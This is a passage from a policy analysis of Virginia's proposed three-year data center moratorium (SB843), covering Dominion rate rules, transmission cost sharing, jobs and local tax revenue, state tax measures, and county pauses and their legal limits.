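- They pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted demand for transmission and distribution, and 60 percent for generation, even if they use less.
- They put up collateral of $1.5 million per megawatt. Customers with strong credit can reduce this by up to 70 percent.
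- A customer that leaves early pays an exit fee to cover the remaining minimum charges.

A data center that contracted for 100 MW but used only 40 MW would pay for 85 MW of transmission once it had finished ramping up. It would also have to post up to $150 million in collateral. In the worked example where only 2,000 MW of the expected 5,000 MW arrived, households would have owed about $990 million instead of $1.09 billion if the data centers had paid for 85 percent of the capacity they contracted for.

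This protection is incomplete. The 14-year term and the collateral apply only to customers who sign service agreements and start service on or after January 1, 2027, and Dominion had more than 12 GW under such agreements in October 2026. The minimum charges also apply to many existing customers, but not to those who started service before 2016. A customer can also cut its contracted demand by 20 percent without a fee if it gives three years' notice. In other work for CloudHQ, E3 found that GS-5 would let Dominion recover most of its stranded costs in the worst case, so other customers could still owe some.

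GS-5 also does little about a data center that opens on time and uses all the power it ordered. Its minimum charges do not include PJM capacity costs, and the order did not change how Dominion divides the cost of power plants. Dominion must propose three alternatives to the average and excess method in its 2027 rate review. Clean Virginia's *State Corporation Commission Approves Dominion Rate Hike, Punts on Data Center Costs* (2025), a press release from an advocacy group that took part in the case, criticized the delay.

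### Lines built for one customer

On July 31, 2026, the SCC addressed some transmission costs by ordering Dominion to write a policy under which a new or expanding large customer must pay toward the substation and lines that connect it to the main grid. E&E News' *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers* describes this as an up-front payment for part of a project's cost.

Before charging a data center for its grid connection, Dominion would subtract the transmission charges it expects to collect from that customer, according to TechInformed's *Virginia sets path to charge data centers for grid links*. If a connection cost $50 million and Dominion expected $30 million in revenue, the data center would pay $20 million up front. Households would not pay for that connection, but the $30 million would not help pay for the rest of the grid. Much of the benefit in the worked example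 came from data centers sharing the older grid costs.

In the same order, the SCC changed how Dominion divides the transmission costs that customers still share, to account for expected growth in large users and the new 85 percent minimum. Utility Dive reported that this cut a planned increase for a typical household from $2.90 a month to $0.94.

The order does not make data centers pay "the full cost" of the transmission their projects require, although Governor Spanberger said it does. It leaves out regional lines such as Valley Link, a 115-mile line planned from Lynchburg to Culpeper that would carry more power toward Northern Virginia. The commissioners said they could later assign such a line to the GS-5 class, according to News From The States' *SCC orders Dominion to develop tariff to assign more transmission costs* (2026). The order also excludes lines the SCC has already approved,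 including the Germanna line in Culpeper County, as Piedmont Environmental Council's *State Corporation Commission Says Virginians Should Not Pay for Data Center Transmission* (2026) points out.

The new policy was not final when the SCC issued its order. Dominion had until late October to file a proposal, and Microsoft had until November to appeal (DiGangi, 2026, *Microsoft ‘preserving its ability’ to challenge data center transmission costs decision*). Amazon had opposed mandatory payments, while Google supported voluntary ones.

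### SB253

In 2026, the legislature tried to address capacity costs with SB253, sponsored by Senator Louise Lucas of Portsmouth. It first passed a version that would have required Dominion to propose charging GS-5 customers for all its net PJM capacity costs and for its costs of financing the distribution equipment that very large customers need before they connect. The SCC estimated that this would lower a typical household's bill by 3.4 percent, or about $5.52 a month, according to WTOP's *Virginia bill would put more energy costs on data centers*.

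That saving was never certain. HB1393, the House companion, contained the identical proposal and let the SCC approve or deny it "in whole or in part."

Spanberger then proposed what WHRO called sweeping alterations, and the legislature accepted the one that removed both specific charges. SB253 became law on May 14, 2026, according to BillTrack50 (2026). The final text, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to amend and reenact § 56-585.1:2* (2026), requires the SCC to "take all measures to reasonably ensure" that other customers do not subsidize large users and that large users do not adversely affect other customers' rates.

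An opinion piece in The Enterprise argued that this protects households better, because the earlier text never required the SCC to shift any costs. The argument has some merit, since the ban on adverse effects could cover more than subsidies. Data centers can raise the capacity price even while paying their full share of it. But the word "reasonably" gives the SCC a lot of discretion, and the law no longer specifies a cost that the SCC must shift. The 2027 rate review will be the first real test of how well the law protects households.

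SB253 applies that instruction to Dominion's generation and distribution rates, but not to its transmission rates, which were the subject of SB339. Neither SB253 nor GS-5, which is a Dominion rate, protects customers of Appalachian Power or the electric cooperatives. JLARC expected most of the future growth to be in the cooperatives' territories.

### Which costs a pause would reach

Under SB843, households would still pay their share of the cost of power lines that Dominion has built or the SCC has approved, and of equipment for already approved data centers.

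A pause could reduce the cost of future substations and lines, including those in cooperative territories. The SCC's July order should already shift much of the cost of single-customer connections in Dominion's territory away from households, so a pause would save them less on those connections. It could save them more on regional lines, whose costs they still share, but only if PJM and Dominion built fewer of these lines in response to lower demand.

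Capacity costs would be hard to reduce with a pause in Virginia alone, because data centers that moved elsewhere in PJM would still push up the regional price. Many projects with firm contracts would go ahead anyway, so the pause would mostly affect capacity auctions for the early 2030s.

If the pause delayed about 1.2 GW of demand, the lower of the earlier estimates, the reduction would be less than a fifth of the region's latest shortfall. Prices are at a cap far below what PJM estimates they would otherwise be, so a reduction that small would make the grid more reliable but would probably not lower the price. It could save customers more if the cap expires while supply is still tight.

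The moratorium could lower or raise what households pay for generation. If Dominion built fewer gas plants, households would avoid part of the cost. If it built them anyway and the data centers came three years late, fewer customers would share the expense in the meantime. GS-5's minimum charges would not recover any of that expense from data centers that had never signed a contract.

The pause would also cover the period when the SCC is likely to decide how to divide the cost of power plants among customers. If the 2027 rate review follows the same timetable as the last one, the SCC will rule in November, four months into the pause. Waiting for that ruling is a weak reason to stop approvals, because the SCC can apply new rates to data centers that are already running. The case for waiting is stronger for up-front connection payments, because the SCC has said these will apply only to future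 projects.

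## Jobs, tax revenue and the industry's case against a pause

SB843 would delay construction work and tax revenue as well as power demand. The industry has long defended itself by citing the jobs and taxes it brings Virginia, and a three-year pause would threaten some of those benefits much more than others.

### What the industry and its allies have argued

The Data Center Coalition's *JLARC statement* responded to the 2024 study, not to SB843. In it, the trade group cited JLARC's estimate that data centers support 74,000 jobs and the industry's 84 percent share of the capital investment that the state's economic development agency tracked from fiscal 2022 to 2024. In October 2025, the agency's president, Jason El Koubi, used the same figures in his reply to a JLARC report on business incentives, Virginia Business reported.

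The coalition's earlier warning about delay and uncertainty concerned HB155. SB843 would cause more delay but perhaps less uncertainty, because the main unknown for developers would be whether legislators would extend the ban. Dominion's objection to the SCC's role in siting under HB155 barely applies to SB843, under which the SCC would not judge where a data center should go.

The Northern Virginia Technology Council (NVTC), a business group, gives larger figures than JLARC. NVTC's *Virginia data centers drive $40 billion in statewide economic impact* (2026) credits the industry with more than 112,000 jobs and nearly $40 billion in economic activity in 2025. JLARC estimated $9.1 billion a year, but the two dollar figures probably measure different things. "Economic activity" in such studies usually means total sales, which counts a supplier's materials once when the supplier sells them and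 again in the price of the finished building. JLARC measured the industry's contribution to the state's gross domestic product (GDP), which avoids that double counting. JLARC also used average spending from fiscal 2021 to 2023, when the industry was smaller.

Construction unions have an interest in the industry's growth. A representative of an electrical workers' union in Northern Virginia told JLARC for its 2024 study that demand from data centers had helped expand the union's apprenticeship program from 300 apprentices per course to 500.

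### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Four-fifths of the jobs in JLARC's estimate come from building and equipping data centers.

| Yearly contribution | Construction | Operations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 59,000 | 15,000 | 74,000 |
| Labor income | $4.3 billion | $1.2 billion | $5.5 billion |
| State GDP | $6.4 billion | $2.7 billion | $9.1 billion |

These totals are just over 1 percent of Virginia's employment, income and GDP. They include jobs at suppliers and at the shops and restaurants where workers spend their pay. About 28,000 of the 59,000 construction-phase jobs are for construction workers.

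A typical data center of 250,000 square feet has about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction and about 50 once it opens. Half of those 50 are contractors, such as electricians and security guards. Some distribution centers employ nearly eight times as many people for the same floor space. JLARC estimated that data centers statewide had just over 8,000 full-time workers in fiscal 2023, including contractors.

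Data center employees and contractors earn about $100,000 a year on average. An electrician starts at about $24 an hour and can make about $56 when fully trained, without a college degree.

SB843 would barely affect the permanent jobs at existing data centers, but construction work depends on a steady supply of new projects. Construction would continue after July 2027 because developers with all their approvals could keep building. A single building takes 12 to 18 months to build, so the sharpest drop in work would probably come in 2029 and 2030, after crews had finished many of the approved projects. A rush of approvals before the ban, or long waits for power, would spread the work over more years.

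The 59,000 jobs are therefore an upper limit on the yearly loss at the spending levels JLARC studied. The estimate also doesn't subtract the jobs that electricians and pipefitters would find elsewhere. Some firms would have difficulty replacing data center work. One construction supplier and contractor told JLARC that data centers made up a third to a half of its current projects and nearly two-thirds of its backlog.

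Data centers' share of Virginia's capital investment is a poor measure of how a pause would affect workers, because much of the money leaves the state. JLARC found that 68 percent of the industry's capital spending goes to computing and mechanical equipment, bought mostly from out-of-state companies, and only 20 percent goes to construction.

### Loudoun's tax on computers

Virginia counties tax business equipment every year, as well as land and buildings. Data centers hold so many expensive computers that the equipment tax can bring in more than the tax on the buildings. They also cost a county little in services, because they have few employees who use the roads or send children to the schools.

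Loudoun depends on this money far more than any other large data center county. In fiscal 2023, data centers provided 31 percent of its local revenue, compared with 7 percent in Prince William. In early 2025, Loudoun's county administrator put the industry's share of general fund revenue at 38 percent, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026*. *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026), an analysis by the civic group Loudoun Coalition, puts data centers at 45 percent of local taxes for the fiscal year that began in July 2026. The three Loudoun percentages are shares of somewhat different totals, but those differences are too small to explain the growth.

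Data centers also provide 69 percent of the year's increase in Loudoun's local tax revenue. The group's figures imply that this revenue will grow by about 9 percent, but would grow by less than 3 percent if data center payments stayed flat. A pause could eventually slow that growth, and the county would then have to spend less than planned or tax homeowners more.

The payments would continue, because the county taxes equipment every year and operators typically replace their computers every five years. A county might assess computers at 50 percent of their purchase price in the first year, then at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. At Loudoun's tax rate of $4.15 per $100, a data center with $150 million of computers would then pay about $3.1 million in the first year and $0.6 million in the fifth. When the operator bought replacements at the same price, the bill would return to $3.1 million.

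If a county's data centers bought their computers in different years, those ups and downs would mostly cancel out, and each building in this example would bring in about $1.9 million a year. If several data centers opened at once, the county's revenue would fall for a few years as the computers aged, and a pause would prevent new buildings from replacing the lost revenue.

Loudoun would have some time to adjust. Revenue would keep growing as approved data centers opened, and most of the loss would come in the early 2030s, when projects blocked by the pause would otherwise have started paying taxes. Loudoun Coalition reports that the county has adopted a strategy to keep its dependence on data center taxes from rising, and that the supervisors recognize the building boom will end. The county also uses some of the money to pay for construction that it would otherwise fund with debt, and it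 can cut that spending more easily than teachers' salaries.

A county can also collect more from its existing data centers by raising its tax rate. In 2026 Prince William raised its rate on computer equipment from $4.15 to $4.50 per $100, according to Occoquan District's *Prince William County Fiscal Year 2027 Budget*. That should bring in about 8 percent more from the same equipment. Loudoun has kept its rate at $4.15 through 2027, Blue Ridge Leader reported.

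Counties that are just beginning to attract the industry could lose more, relative to their budgets. Williams, a Louisa County official, said in Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate* that revenue from the county's current campuses could eventually exceed its operating budget. SB843 could delay part of that revenue if some of the campuses' buildings still needed site plans in July 2027. Williams also argued that if Louisa refused a data center, neighboring Goochland or Hanover would take it. A statewide pause would stop those counties too, so this is a good argument only against a pause in a single county.

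The poorest parts of the state have the most to gain from data center taxes, but JLARC found that many of them struggle to attract the industry because they lack large flat sites near high-voltage lines. AI training may improve their chances because it doesn't need to be done near customers. A statewide pause would close that opportunity for three years.

### The sales tax exemption

Since 2010 Virginia has let qualifying data centers and their tenants buy servers, cooling equipment, generators and similar items without paying sales tax. A company must normally invest $150 million and create 50 jobs that pay at least one and a half times the local average wage. In economically distressed areas the minimum is $75 million and 10 jobs. About 90 percent of the industry uses the exemption, which expires in 2035.

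The exemption is by far Virginia's largest business incentive. It cost the state $2.7 billion from fiscal 2015 to 2024, more than half of its incentive spending, according to a JLARC review reported in Axios' *Watchdog* (2025). About $1 billion of that was in fiscal 2024, up from $683 million the year before. The cost would keep rising during a pause, because approved data centers would still open and existing ones would still replace their computers.

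JLARC estimated that for each dollar of sales tax the state gives up through the data center exemption, it gets back 48 cents in other taxes, compared with 41 cents for the average Virginia incentive. The exemption supports 84 jobs for each $1 million in forgone tax, compared with 58 for the average incentive. According to Cardinal News' *A state study found that data center tax break was Virginia's 2nd-best* (2026), only grants produced more jobs per dollar.

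Those estimates depend on how many data centers came to Virginia because of the exemption. If a company would have come anyway, the state gives up tax revenue without gaining any investment. JLARC's 2019 study attributed 90 percent of the investment to the exemption, according to *Data Center Academic Report* (2022). But the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Tax Exemption Summary* (2025) attributes 30 percent of that state's data centers to a similar exemption. If JLARC's newer estimate still uses 90 percent, applying Georgia's figure would cut the return from 48 cents to about 16.

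Under the exemption, Virginia collects no state sales tax on a new data center's servers, and it would collect none if the data center were never built. A pause would therefore not save the state $1 for each dollar of tax exempted, and it would delay the other taxes that construction and operations generate. The state could collect the forgone sales tax only if it changed the exemption and data centers still bought equipment.

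### The tax on electricity

In 2026 the Senate tried to repeal the exemption through the state budget. The dispute sharply divided Democratic leaders, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Energy Tax on Data Centers* (2026). The compromise, which legislators passed on June 22, kept the exemption but taxed the electricity that data centers use. Governor Spanberger signed it on June 30, according to law firm Williams Mullen's summary, *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026).

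The rate is 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a data center drawing a steady 100 MW would owe about $9.6 million a year. The tax also covers electricity that operators generate themselves, so they can't avoid it by building a gas plant on site.

The tax took effect on July 1, 2026 and ends before July 1, 2028. Each fiscal year, up to $600 million goes to the state's general fund. The SCC must refund anything above that to operators in proportion to the tax they paid, after deducting its administrative costs. If the tax raised $750 million, operators would get back about $150 million, which would lower the effective rate to about 0.9 cents.

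The data centers that JLARC counted in 2024 would owe about $490 million a year if they drew a steady 5,050 MW. The tax would reach its $600 million cap at about 6,200 MW. Demand has grown since 2024, so revenue could reach the cap before the tax expires. That would still be only 60 percent of what the exemption cost the state in fiscal 2024. The tax also does not directly lower household electric bills, because the money goes to the general budget rather than to utilities.

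SB843 would cost the state almost no revenue from this tax as it now stands. A data center approved in July 2027 would take at least a year to build, so it would use little power before the tax ended. If legislators renewed the tax with the same cap, a pause would reduce state revenue only in years when collections fell below $600 million.

### Would investment move to other states?

Data center companies told JLARC that they choose sites mainly based on taxes, power, land, workforce, customers' needs, regulation and costs. Their representatives all said that ending Virginia's tax exemption would make it harder to attract new data centers and keep existing ones. The companies benefit financially from the exemption, but its size makes their claim plausible. It can save a company $9 million to $15.5 million on a single building and its first set of equipment, and more each time the company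 replaces that equipment.

Companies have many alternatives to Virginia. At the time of JLARC's report, 34 states had a sales tax exemption for data centers, including every state that borders Virginia, and four more had no sales tax. Among the main US markets, only California and northern New Jersey lacked an exemption, and JLARC noted that both markets were small given how close they were to large populations and major industries. High land and power costs may also explain their small size.

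But the effects of tax breaks are weak evidence of what a moratorium would do. A company that values Ashburn's network connections can pay a higher tax to stay near them, but a ban on approvals would stop it from getting permission for a new data center there. Georgia's finding that 70 percent of its data centers would have come without a tax break therefore doesn't mean that 70 percent of Virginia's developers would wait until 2030.

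Developers' response to Dominion's connection delays is better evidence. Despite the delays, the capacity under contract with Dominion rose by about 8 GW between July 2025 and October 2026. Some of those projects are speculative or have duplicates in other states, but many developers are evidently willing to wait a long time to build in Virginia.

The companies most likely to leave are those that need power soon and don't need to be close to customers, such as some that train AI models. JLARC's finding that companies like to move quickly once they have chosen a site supports this. Cloud companies with many customers around Washington, and firms that rent space to them, have stronger reasons to stay.

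Extending the moratorium would damage investment more than the original three years. Companies typically compare costs over 15 to 20 years when they choose a site, so they may tolerate a three-year delay. But buying land in Virginia would be risky if the state might renew the ban in 2030.

Some of the states competing with Virginia are also becoming less generous with tax breaks. Ohio's exemption cost $1.6 billion in 2025, eleven times the original estimate, according to CBS News' *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*. Texas expects its exemption to cost $3.3 billion over the two-year 2028–29 budget, and its senators are reexamining it, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas Senate Lawmakers Reexamine Data Center Tax Breaks*. Minnesota has begun to scale back its incentives as public opposition grows, Wisconsin Watch (2026) reported.

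### Pauses in other states

Maine's governor vetoed a moratorium, but the governors of New York and Texas imposed pauses in the summer of 2026 without waiting for a moratorium law. New York's pause lasts up to one year and covers state permits for large data centers, while Texas's covers new grid connections.

It is too early to tell from either pause how much investment a moratorium drives away. Both were less than six months old in early December 2026, and a data center takes at least a year to build. Construction could continue for some time on projects that already had their permits or connections, even if developers had stopped planning new ones. SB843 would also last at least three times as long as New York's pause, so a small effect in New York would not guarantee a small one in Virginia.

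The two pauses make it harder to argue that developers could just take their projects elsewhere. A company that left Virginia for Texas in August 2026 would have found new connections halted there too. Companies may be more likely to move to the states around Virginia, especially if they want to stay near Ashburn. If several of those states also adopted pauses, developers would have more reason to wait for Virginia to reopen.

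## Local governments and residents

Local governments in Virginia acted before the state did. Several slowed or stopped data center approvals in 2026. Even Loudoun County, which depends on data center taxes, adopted a 12-month pause in November, about a month after Perry filed SB843. In Texas and New York, the governors ordered the pauses.

Michael Turner, vice chair of Loudoun's Board of Supervisors, said in the D.C. Bar's *Data Center Boom* that the industry's growth went well until 2015, when suitable industrial land became scarce. Loudoun allowed data centers by right in some other zones, so developers could build closer to homes without the board's approval.

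### How Loudoun ended by-right approval

On March 18, 2025, Loudoun's supervisors voted 7 to 2 to end by-right approval for data centers, after voting 5 to 4 to exempt many projects already under review, according to the county administrator's *Action Report of the March 18, 2025, Board of Supervisors Business Meeting* (Hemstreet, 2025).

Supervisor Juli Briskman tried to remove the exemption for administrative applications, such as site plans, but the motion failed 4 to 5. Supervisor Kershner tried to move the exemption's cutoff from February 12 to the day of the meeting, and lost 2 to 7. Because of the earlier date, developers gained nothing by rushing to file applications in the five weeks before the vote. SB843 has no similar cutoff, and localities could keep approving data centers until the ban began.

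The 2025 vote was the first phase of a longer review. The second phase is meant to set new standards for data centers and substations, and staff expected it to take about 14 months from April 2025, McGuireWoods reported. By July 2026 the county expected to finish in spring 2027, almost a year late. One county may therefore need two years to rewrite its own zoning. A state plan that also covered power supply, which no one is writing, could easily take most of SB843's three years.

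### The 23 exempted projects

In September 2026, 23 of the exempted data centers were still in development. Briskman and Supervisor Laura TeKrony wanted to apply the new rules to them, with public hearings and a final board vote on each, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

On September 1 the Loudoun County board postponed the decision and asked the county attorney for a legal opinion by October 6. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County delays vote on proposal* describes the 23 as exempt from a "moratorium", but in 2025 the board ended only by-right approval.

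Supervisors said they wanted to avoid lawsuits. They had reason to worry, because the board had formally promised these developers that the old rules would apply, and some developers may have vested rights. SB843 would pose the same problem statewide. Even if the 23 projects kept their exemption, SB843 would stop any that still lacked an approved site plan in July 2027, unless a court found that the owner had vested rights.

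### The 12-month pause

The county's pause began as a broader proposal. On July 22, 2026, the board voted 6 to 1 for Briskman's motion to have staff study pausing the processing of all data center applications, including those for substations, until the new standards were ready. The proposal also covered site plans, according to w.media's *Data center capital Loudoun County moves to pause new data center builds* (2026).

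Briskman said residents had been "begging us to do something" (States Newsroom, *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes*, 2026). Briskman credited data center taxes with helping the county fully fund its schools and build a $16 million crisis center, but said Loudoun had become too reliant on that revenue.

The board adopted a narrower pause on November 17. The vote was 7 to 1, with one abstention, according to EcoPortal's *Loudoun County en Virginia frena durante un año la aprobación* (2026). That report and Cornfield's *Loudoun County, U.S. Data Center Capital, Pauses New Data Center Projects* (2026) describe a 12-month pause. On the night of the vote, Yurrita's *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* (2026) reported a 10-month pause.

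The pause stops the county from processing "legislative applications" for data centers and substations. These are requests that the elected board itself decides, such as rezonings and special exceptions. The stated purpose is to give the county time to finish its review. The board may consider exempting applications that affect grid reliability.

According to EcoPortal, the county's pause does not cover site plans. Developers who already have a rezoning or special exception can still get site plans approved, and so can the owners of the 23 exempted projects if their exemption still stands. SB843 would also stop site plan approvals and state permits, and it would last three times as long. A supervisor who voted for the county's pause could still oppose the bill because it lasts longer or because the county would lose control over when approvals resumed.

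The Data Center Coalition objected that Loudoun's pause could hurt jobs and investment and lead to legal disputes. Even without a pause, two companies have sued the county and its board over separate denials, as *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications* (Key, 2026) reported on December 4. Such cases are difficult for developers to win because Virginia courts generally uphold a zoning refusal if reasonable people could disagree about it.

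### Why Loudoun included substations

In March 2025 the board approved a substation for an electric cooperative through its consent agenda, a list of items that members pass together without debate. By late 2026, substations had become a major subject of dispute.

On November 5, twelve days before the pause, supervisors voted 6 to 3 to approve Dominion's Golden Substation in Sterling, at one end of the Aspen–Golden line. Chair Phyllis Randall, Briskman and TeKrony voted no, according to All Virginia News' *Loudoun supervisors approve Dominion Golden Substation 6-3* (2026). The substation needed the board's approval, unlike the transmission lines it would connect to. The board had already delayed the vote once.

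That gave the county bargaining power. Vantage Data Centers runs a nearby campus around the clock on natural gas turbines because Dominion had said it could not supply power until 2040. Neighbors had complained for months about the turbines' high-pitched noise and emissions. Before the vote, Dominion agreed to power the campus in about two years, after which Vantage would dismantle the turbines. Opponents of the substation urged the board not to tie its approval to that promise.

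The Vantage case illustrates a risk that a pause should account for. A data center that cannot get grid power may generate its own, and its neighbors may find that worse than a substation. A pause that blocks substations could also keep existing turbines running longer. Loudoun's exception for grid reliability might prevent this in some cases. SB843's reported provisions include no similar exception, though a substation that serves the wider grid might not count as a data center project.

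### Whether a county may impose a pause

Loudoun County Attorney Leo Rogers told supervisors in July that moratoriums are illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances, according to *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), a review by the law firm Venable. He cited Virginia Beach's delay of building permits during a water crisis as an example of an exception. Rogers also warned that a pause probably could not cover applications that staff approve, which may explain why the board left site plans out.

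The leading case is *Board of Supervisors v. Horne* (1975). Fairfax County had suspended the filing of most site plans and preliminary subdivision plans while it rewrote its planning and zoning rules. Landowners sued, and the Virginia Supreme Court held that the county had no power to do this. Under the Dillon Rule, a county needs a grant of power from the legislature, and no statute authorized a suspension. The court also could not infer that power, because state law already required localities to act on such plans within a fixed time.

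County staff generally have 60 days or less to act on a site plan, and a developer can go to court if staff miss the deadline. A county pause long enough to be useful would break that rule.

The law is less clear on the applications that Loudoun did pause. *Horne* concerned plans that a county must approve if they meet its rules, while supervisors may refuse a rezoning. They also have much longer to decide, because Section 15.2-2286 of the Virginia Code gives a county up to 12 months to act on a rezoning application, unless the applicant agrees to wait or withdraws it.

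A 12-month pause barely fits within the statute's 12-month limit for deciding rezoning applications. If a developer applied on the day the pause began, the board could decide just as the pause ended. But if the developer had applied in May 2026, the deadline would fall in May 2027, about halfway through the pause. The board would then have to make an exception, refuse the application or risk a lawsuit. Winning that lawsuit would gain the developer little, because a court enforcing the deadline would normally order the board to decide, not to approve the project. The limit refers to zoning amendments, so it may not protect someone who needs only a special exception.

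Loudoun could therefore get much the same result by refusing applications one at a time. The pause mainly lets it avoid hearings on projects under standards it is about to replace.

A permanent ban may be easier for a locality to defend in court than a temporary one. Virginia law expressly lets localities decide which uses their zones allow, but gives them no general authority to stop processing applications. Front Royal adopted a moratorium in June, according to Venable, and by late July the town was drafting a rule to remove data centers from all its zoning districts, States Newsroom reported. A developer could still challenge a complete exclusion as unreasonable.

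*Horne* would not block SB843 because the case limits what a county may do without the legislature's permission. The General Assembly can suspend its own deadlines. It could also let each county decide whether to pause new data centers.

In Maryland, where counties have broader home-rule powers, local governments have gone further. In June 2026, Montgomery County's executive paused new data center permit applications for six months, and in July, Prince George's County adopted a two-year moratorium.

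### Officials who want the state to act

Some Virginia officials have concluded that only the state government can stop new projects. In June 2026, Stafford County's supervisors discussed residents' concerns about rapid growth. *Stafford County Processes 11 Data Center Applications*, a Potomac Local News report on the meeting, summarized the county's position as "No Moratorium Possible". Stafford had 11 applications under review and five approved projects, three of them under construction.

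Stafford County had received no new data center applications since September 2025, after it adopted stricter zoning rules. Nine months is a short time, and developers may have had other reasons not to apply, such as long waits for electricity. Still, the rules may have had much of the effect that a moratorium would have on new applications, and the county needed no new legal authority to adopt them.

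In August 2026, Spotsylvania County's supervisors voted 4 to 2 to urge Governor Spanberger to enact a statewide moratorium so that Virginia could study the industry's future, according to *Prince William Supervisor Boddye Seeks Authority to Pause High-Demand Projects* (Kiser, 2026). The vote came two months before Perry released SB843, so it supported the idea of a statewide moratorium, not the bill's terms.

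Kenny Boddye, a Prince William County supervisor, wants localities to decide whether to pause projects. Boddye asked the state to give them explicit authority to defer decisions on data centers and other resource-intensive industrial projects while officials study the effects on water, power and air quality. This would solve the problem in *Horne* without forcing a pause on counties that don't want one. But a developer could still move to another county, which a statewide moratorium would prevent.

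Kiser also reported that Boddye has received substantial campaign contributions from data center developers and landowners, and handles government affairs for a developer that is trying to attract data centers to a site in West Virginia. In 2023, Boddye abstained from the vote that cleared the way for the PW Digital Gateway, a massive, now-defunct project. More recently, Boddye has supported higher taxes on large electricity users and voted against other very large projects.

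Prince William County's board has already used its existing powers to restrict data centers. In June 2026 it voted 7 to 0, with one supervisor absent, to give "the highest priority" to a zoning change for data centers (Prince William County, 2026). The change targeted the county's Data Center Opportunity Zone Overlay District, where developers could build data centers by right. On September 22 the board voted unanimously to end those automatic approvals (Lewis, *Prince William County board unanimously votes to end automatic data center approvals*).

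In July, after a five-hour hearing, the same board voted 8 to 0 against the plan for the Dulles South Innovation Center, a nearly 2,000-acre campus with 43 million square feet of data centers, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans*. The developer needed the county to change its long-range plan for about 252 parcels, mostly from farm and forest land to industrial or mixed use. WTOP called such refusals rare, which suggests that counties' infrequent use of their powers has mattered as much as the limits on those powers.

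Chesapeake voted to delay its review of data center applications for eight months, and Suffolk paused new applications while it reviewed its rules. Frederick County, like Prince William, chose instead to work on ending by-right approval.

### Fairfax, and counties that want data centers

Fairfax County's supervisors want state help and want to keep their own say. In November 2026 they supported an executive order from Governor Spanberger that promises more public information about projects and a stronger state role on energy, air and water. They also took steps to "preserve local influence" and asked for a report within 120 days, according to Fairfax County's *Board of Supervisors supports new state effort to increase data center transparency* (2026). SB843 would prevent the county from approving any new data center for three years, though it could still refuse them.

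That loss would matter more to counties trying to attract the industry, such as Louisa. Goochland County, west of Richmond, created a "Technology Overlay District" in November 2025 to attract data centers, according to residents who opposed it. Goochland could continue to approve projects under Boddye's proposal but would have to stop under SB843.

Many residents of such counties support a state ban because they have already failed to persuade their own supervisors, so giving those supervisors more power would not help them.

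### Residents and conservation groups

In 2026, the legislature collected written public comments on HB1515, the earlier moratorium bill. The comments in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for HB1515* overwhelmingly supported the bill, and a large share came from Goochland. One couple there had bought a new home in March 2025, four months before the county announced its plans for the district. A developer then proposed adding 900 acres to the district for an eight-building campus next to their neighborhood, on land with no existing power lines.

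Besides electricity, the commenters wrote about noise, drinking water, diesel exhaust, home values and secret negotiations. Residents of the Roanoke area complained that Botetourt County had spent a year and a half on a deal with Google without public input. A moratorium would delay the next such deal but would not require the county to negotiate in public.

Several people argued more narrowly that localities should stop approving data centers until utilities can power those already approved. The pause in HB1515 would have ended once utilities had met all pending data center connection requests or on July 1, 2028, whichever came first. One commenter asked for a pause until the state could manage the 47 gigawatts "already promised" by Dominion. "Promised" overstates the commitment, because almost two-thirds of that capacity was only at the engineering stage in July 2025. But zoning approvals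 have outpaced available power, as the Vantage campus illustrates.

On October 24, soon after Perry filed SB843, hundreds of people rallied in Richmond for a moratorium, citing energy costs and the environment (Nwoko, *Rally in Richmond to stop Virginia data centers*, 2026). Later that month, residents gathered at a data center campus in Gainesville to ask Prince William's supervisors for a 12-month pause on new applications (Potomac Local News, *Gainesville residents seek 12-month data center pause*, 2026). The county had ended by-right approval only weeks earlier, which gave residents the right to a public hearing, but these residents still wanted a pause.

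Rallies and comment pages attract the people who feel most strongly, and those who live near a proposed campus have more reason to take part than those who would benefit from its taxes. The turnout is good evidence that opposition has spread well beyond Loudoun, but it can't be used to estimate what share of Virginians want a moratorium. A poll of a representative sample could be, although its wording would matter a great deal. People might answer differently if the question mentioned electric bills rather than school funding.

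The Piedmont Environmental Council, which asked for a pause in January 2026, also wants changes that SB843 would not make. Its *Data Centers in Loudoun* calls on Loudoun County to keep supporting rules that charge data centers for the transmission lines and power plants they need, and to promote batteries and solar power. It suggests that residents ask whether the county will help pay to bury transmission lines and how it is preparing for a fall in data center revenue.

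The group also wants residents to ask why Loudoun supported extending the sales tax exemption for data centers. Loudoun has a good financial reason to support it, because the state bears most of its cost while the county taxes the computers. Loudoun can therefore pause new data centers and still want existing ones to keep replacing their equipment.

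## The governor's plan, rival bills and the 2027 vote

Governor Abigail Spanberger signed Executive Order 22, on data centers, weeks after Spotsylvania County's supervisors urged her to enact a statewide moratorium. The order took effect on September 18, 2026, less than a month before Perry released SB843. It "stops short of a moratorium on development" (Beyer, 2026, *Spanberger issues executive order to hold data centers 'accountable'*).

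Spanberger presented the order together with proposals for the 2027 legislative session and called the package the Data Center Accountability Framework. Only the order is in force, though some coverage does not distinguish it from the proposals.

### What the order does now

The order has five aims, or "pillars". lowkell (2026), in *VA Gov. Abigail Spanberger Lays Out "New Nation-Leading Standards and Initiatives"*, a post on the Democratic-leaning blog Blue Virginia, quotes them in full. In short:

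- Communities should learn about a project early and have a real part in the decision.
- Data centers should meet high standards for air, water, land and noise, including their combined effects on an area.
- They should pay their fair share of grid and public costs, and their growth should lower other customers' energy costs.
- They should support clean power and be able to adjust their demand to help the grid.
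- They should bring good jobs, training and business for local suppliers.

A developer breaks no law by falling short of these aims. The order works mainly by telling state agencies what to do.

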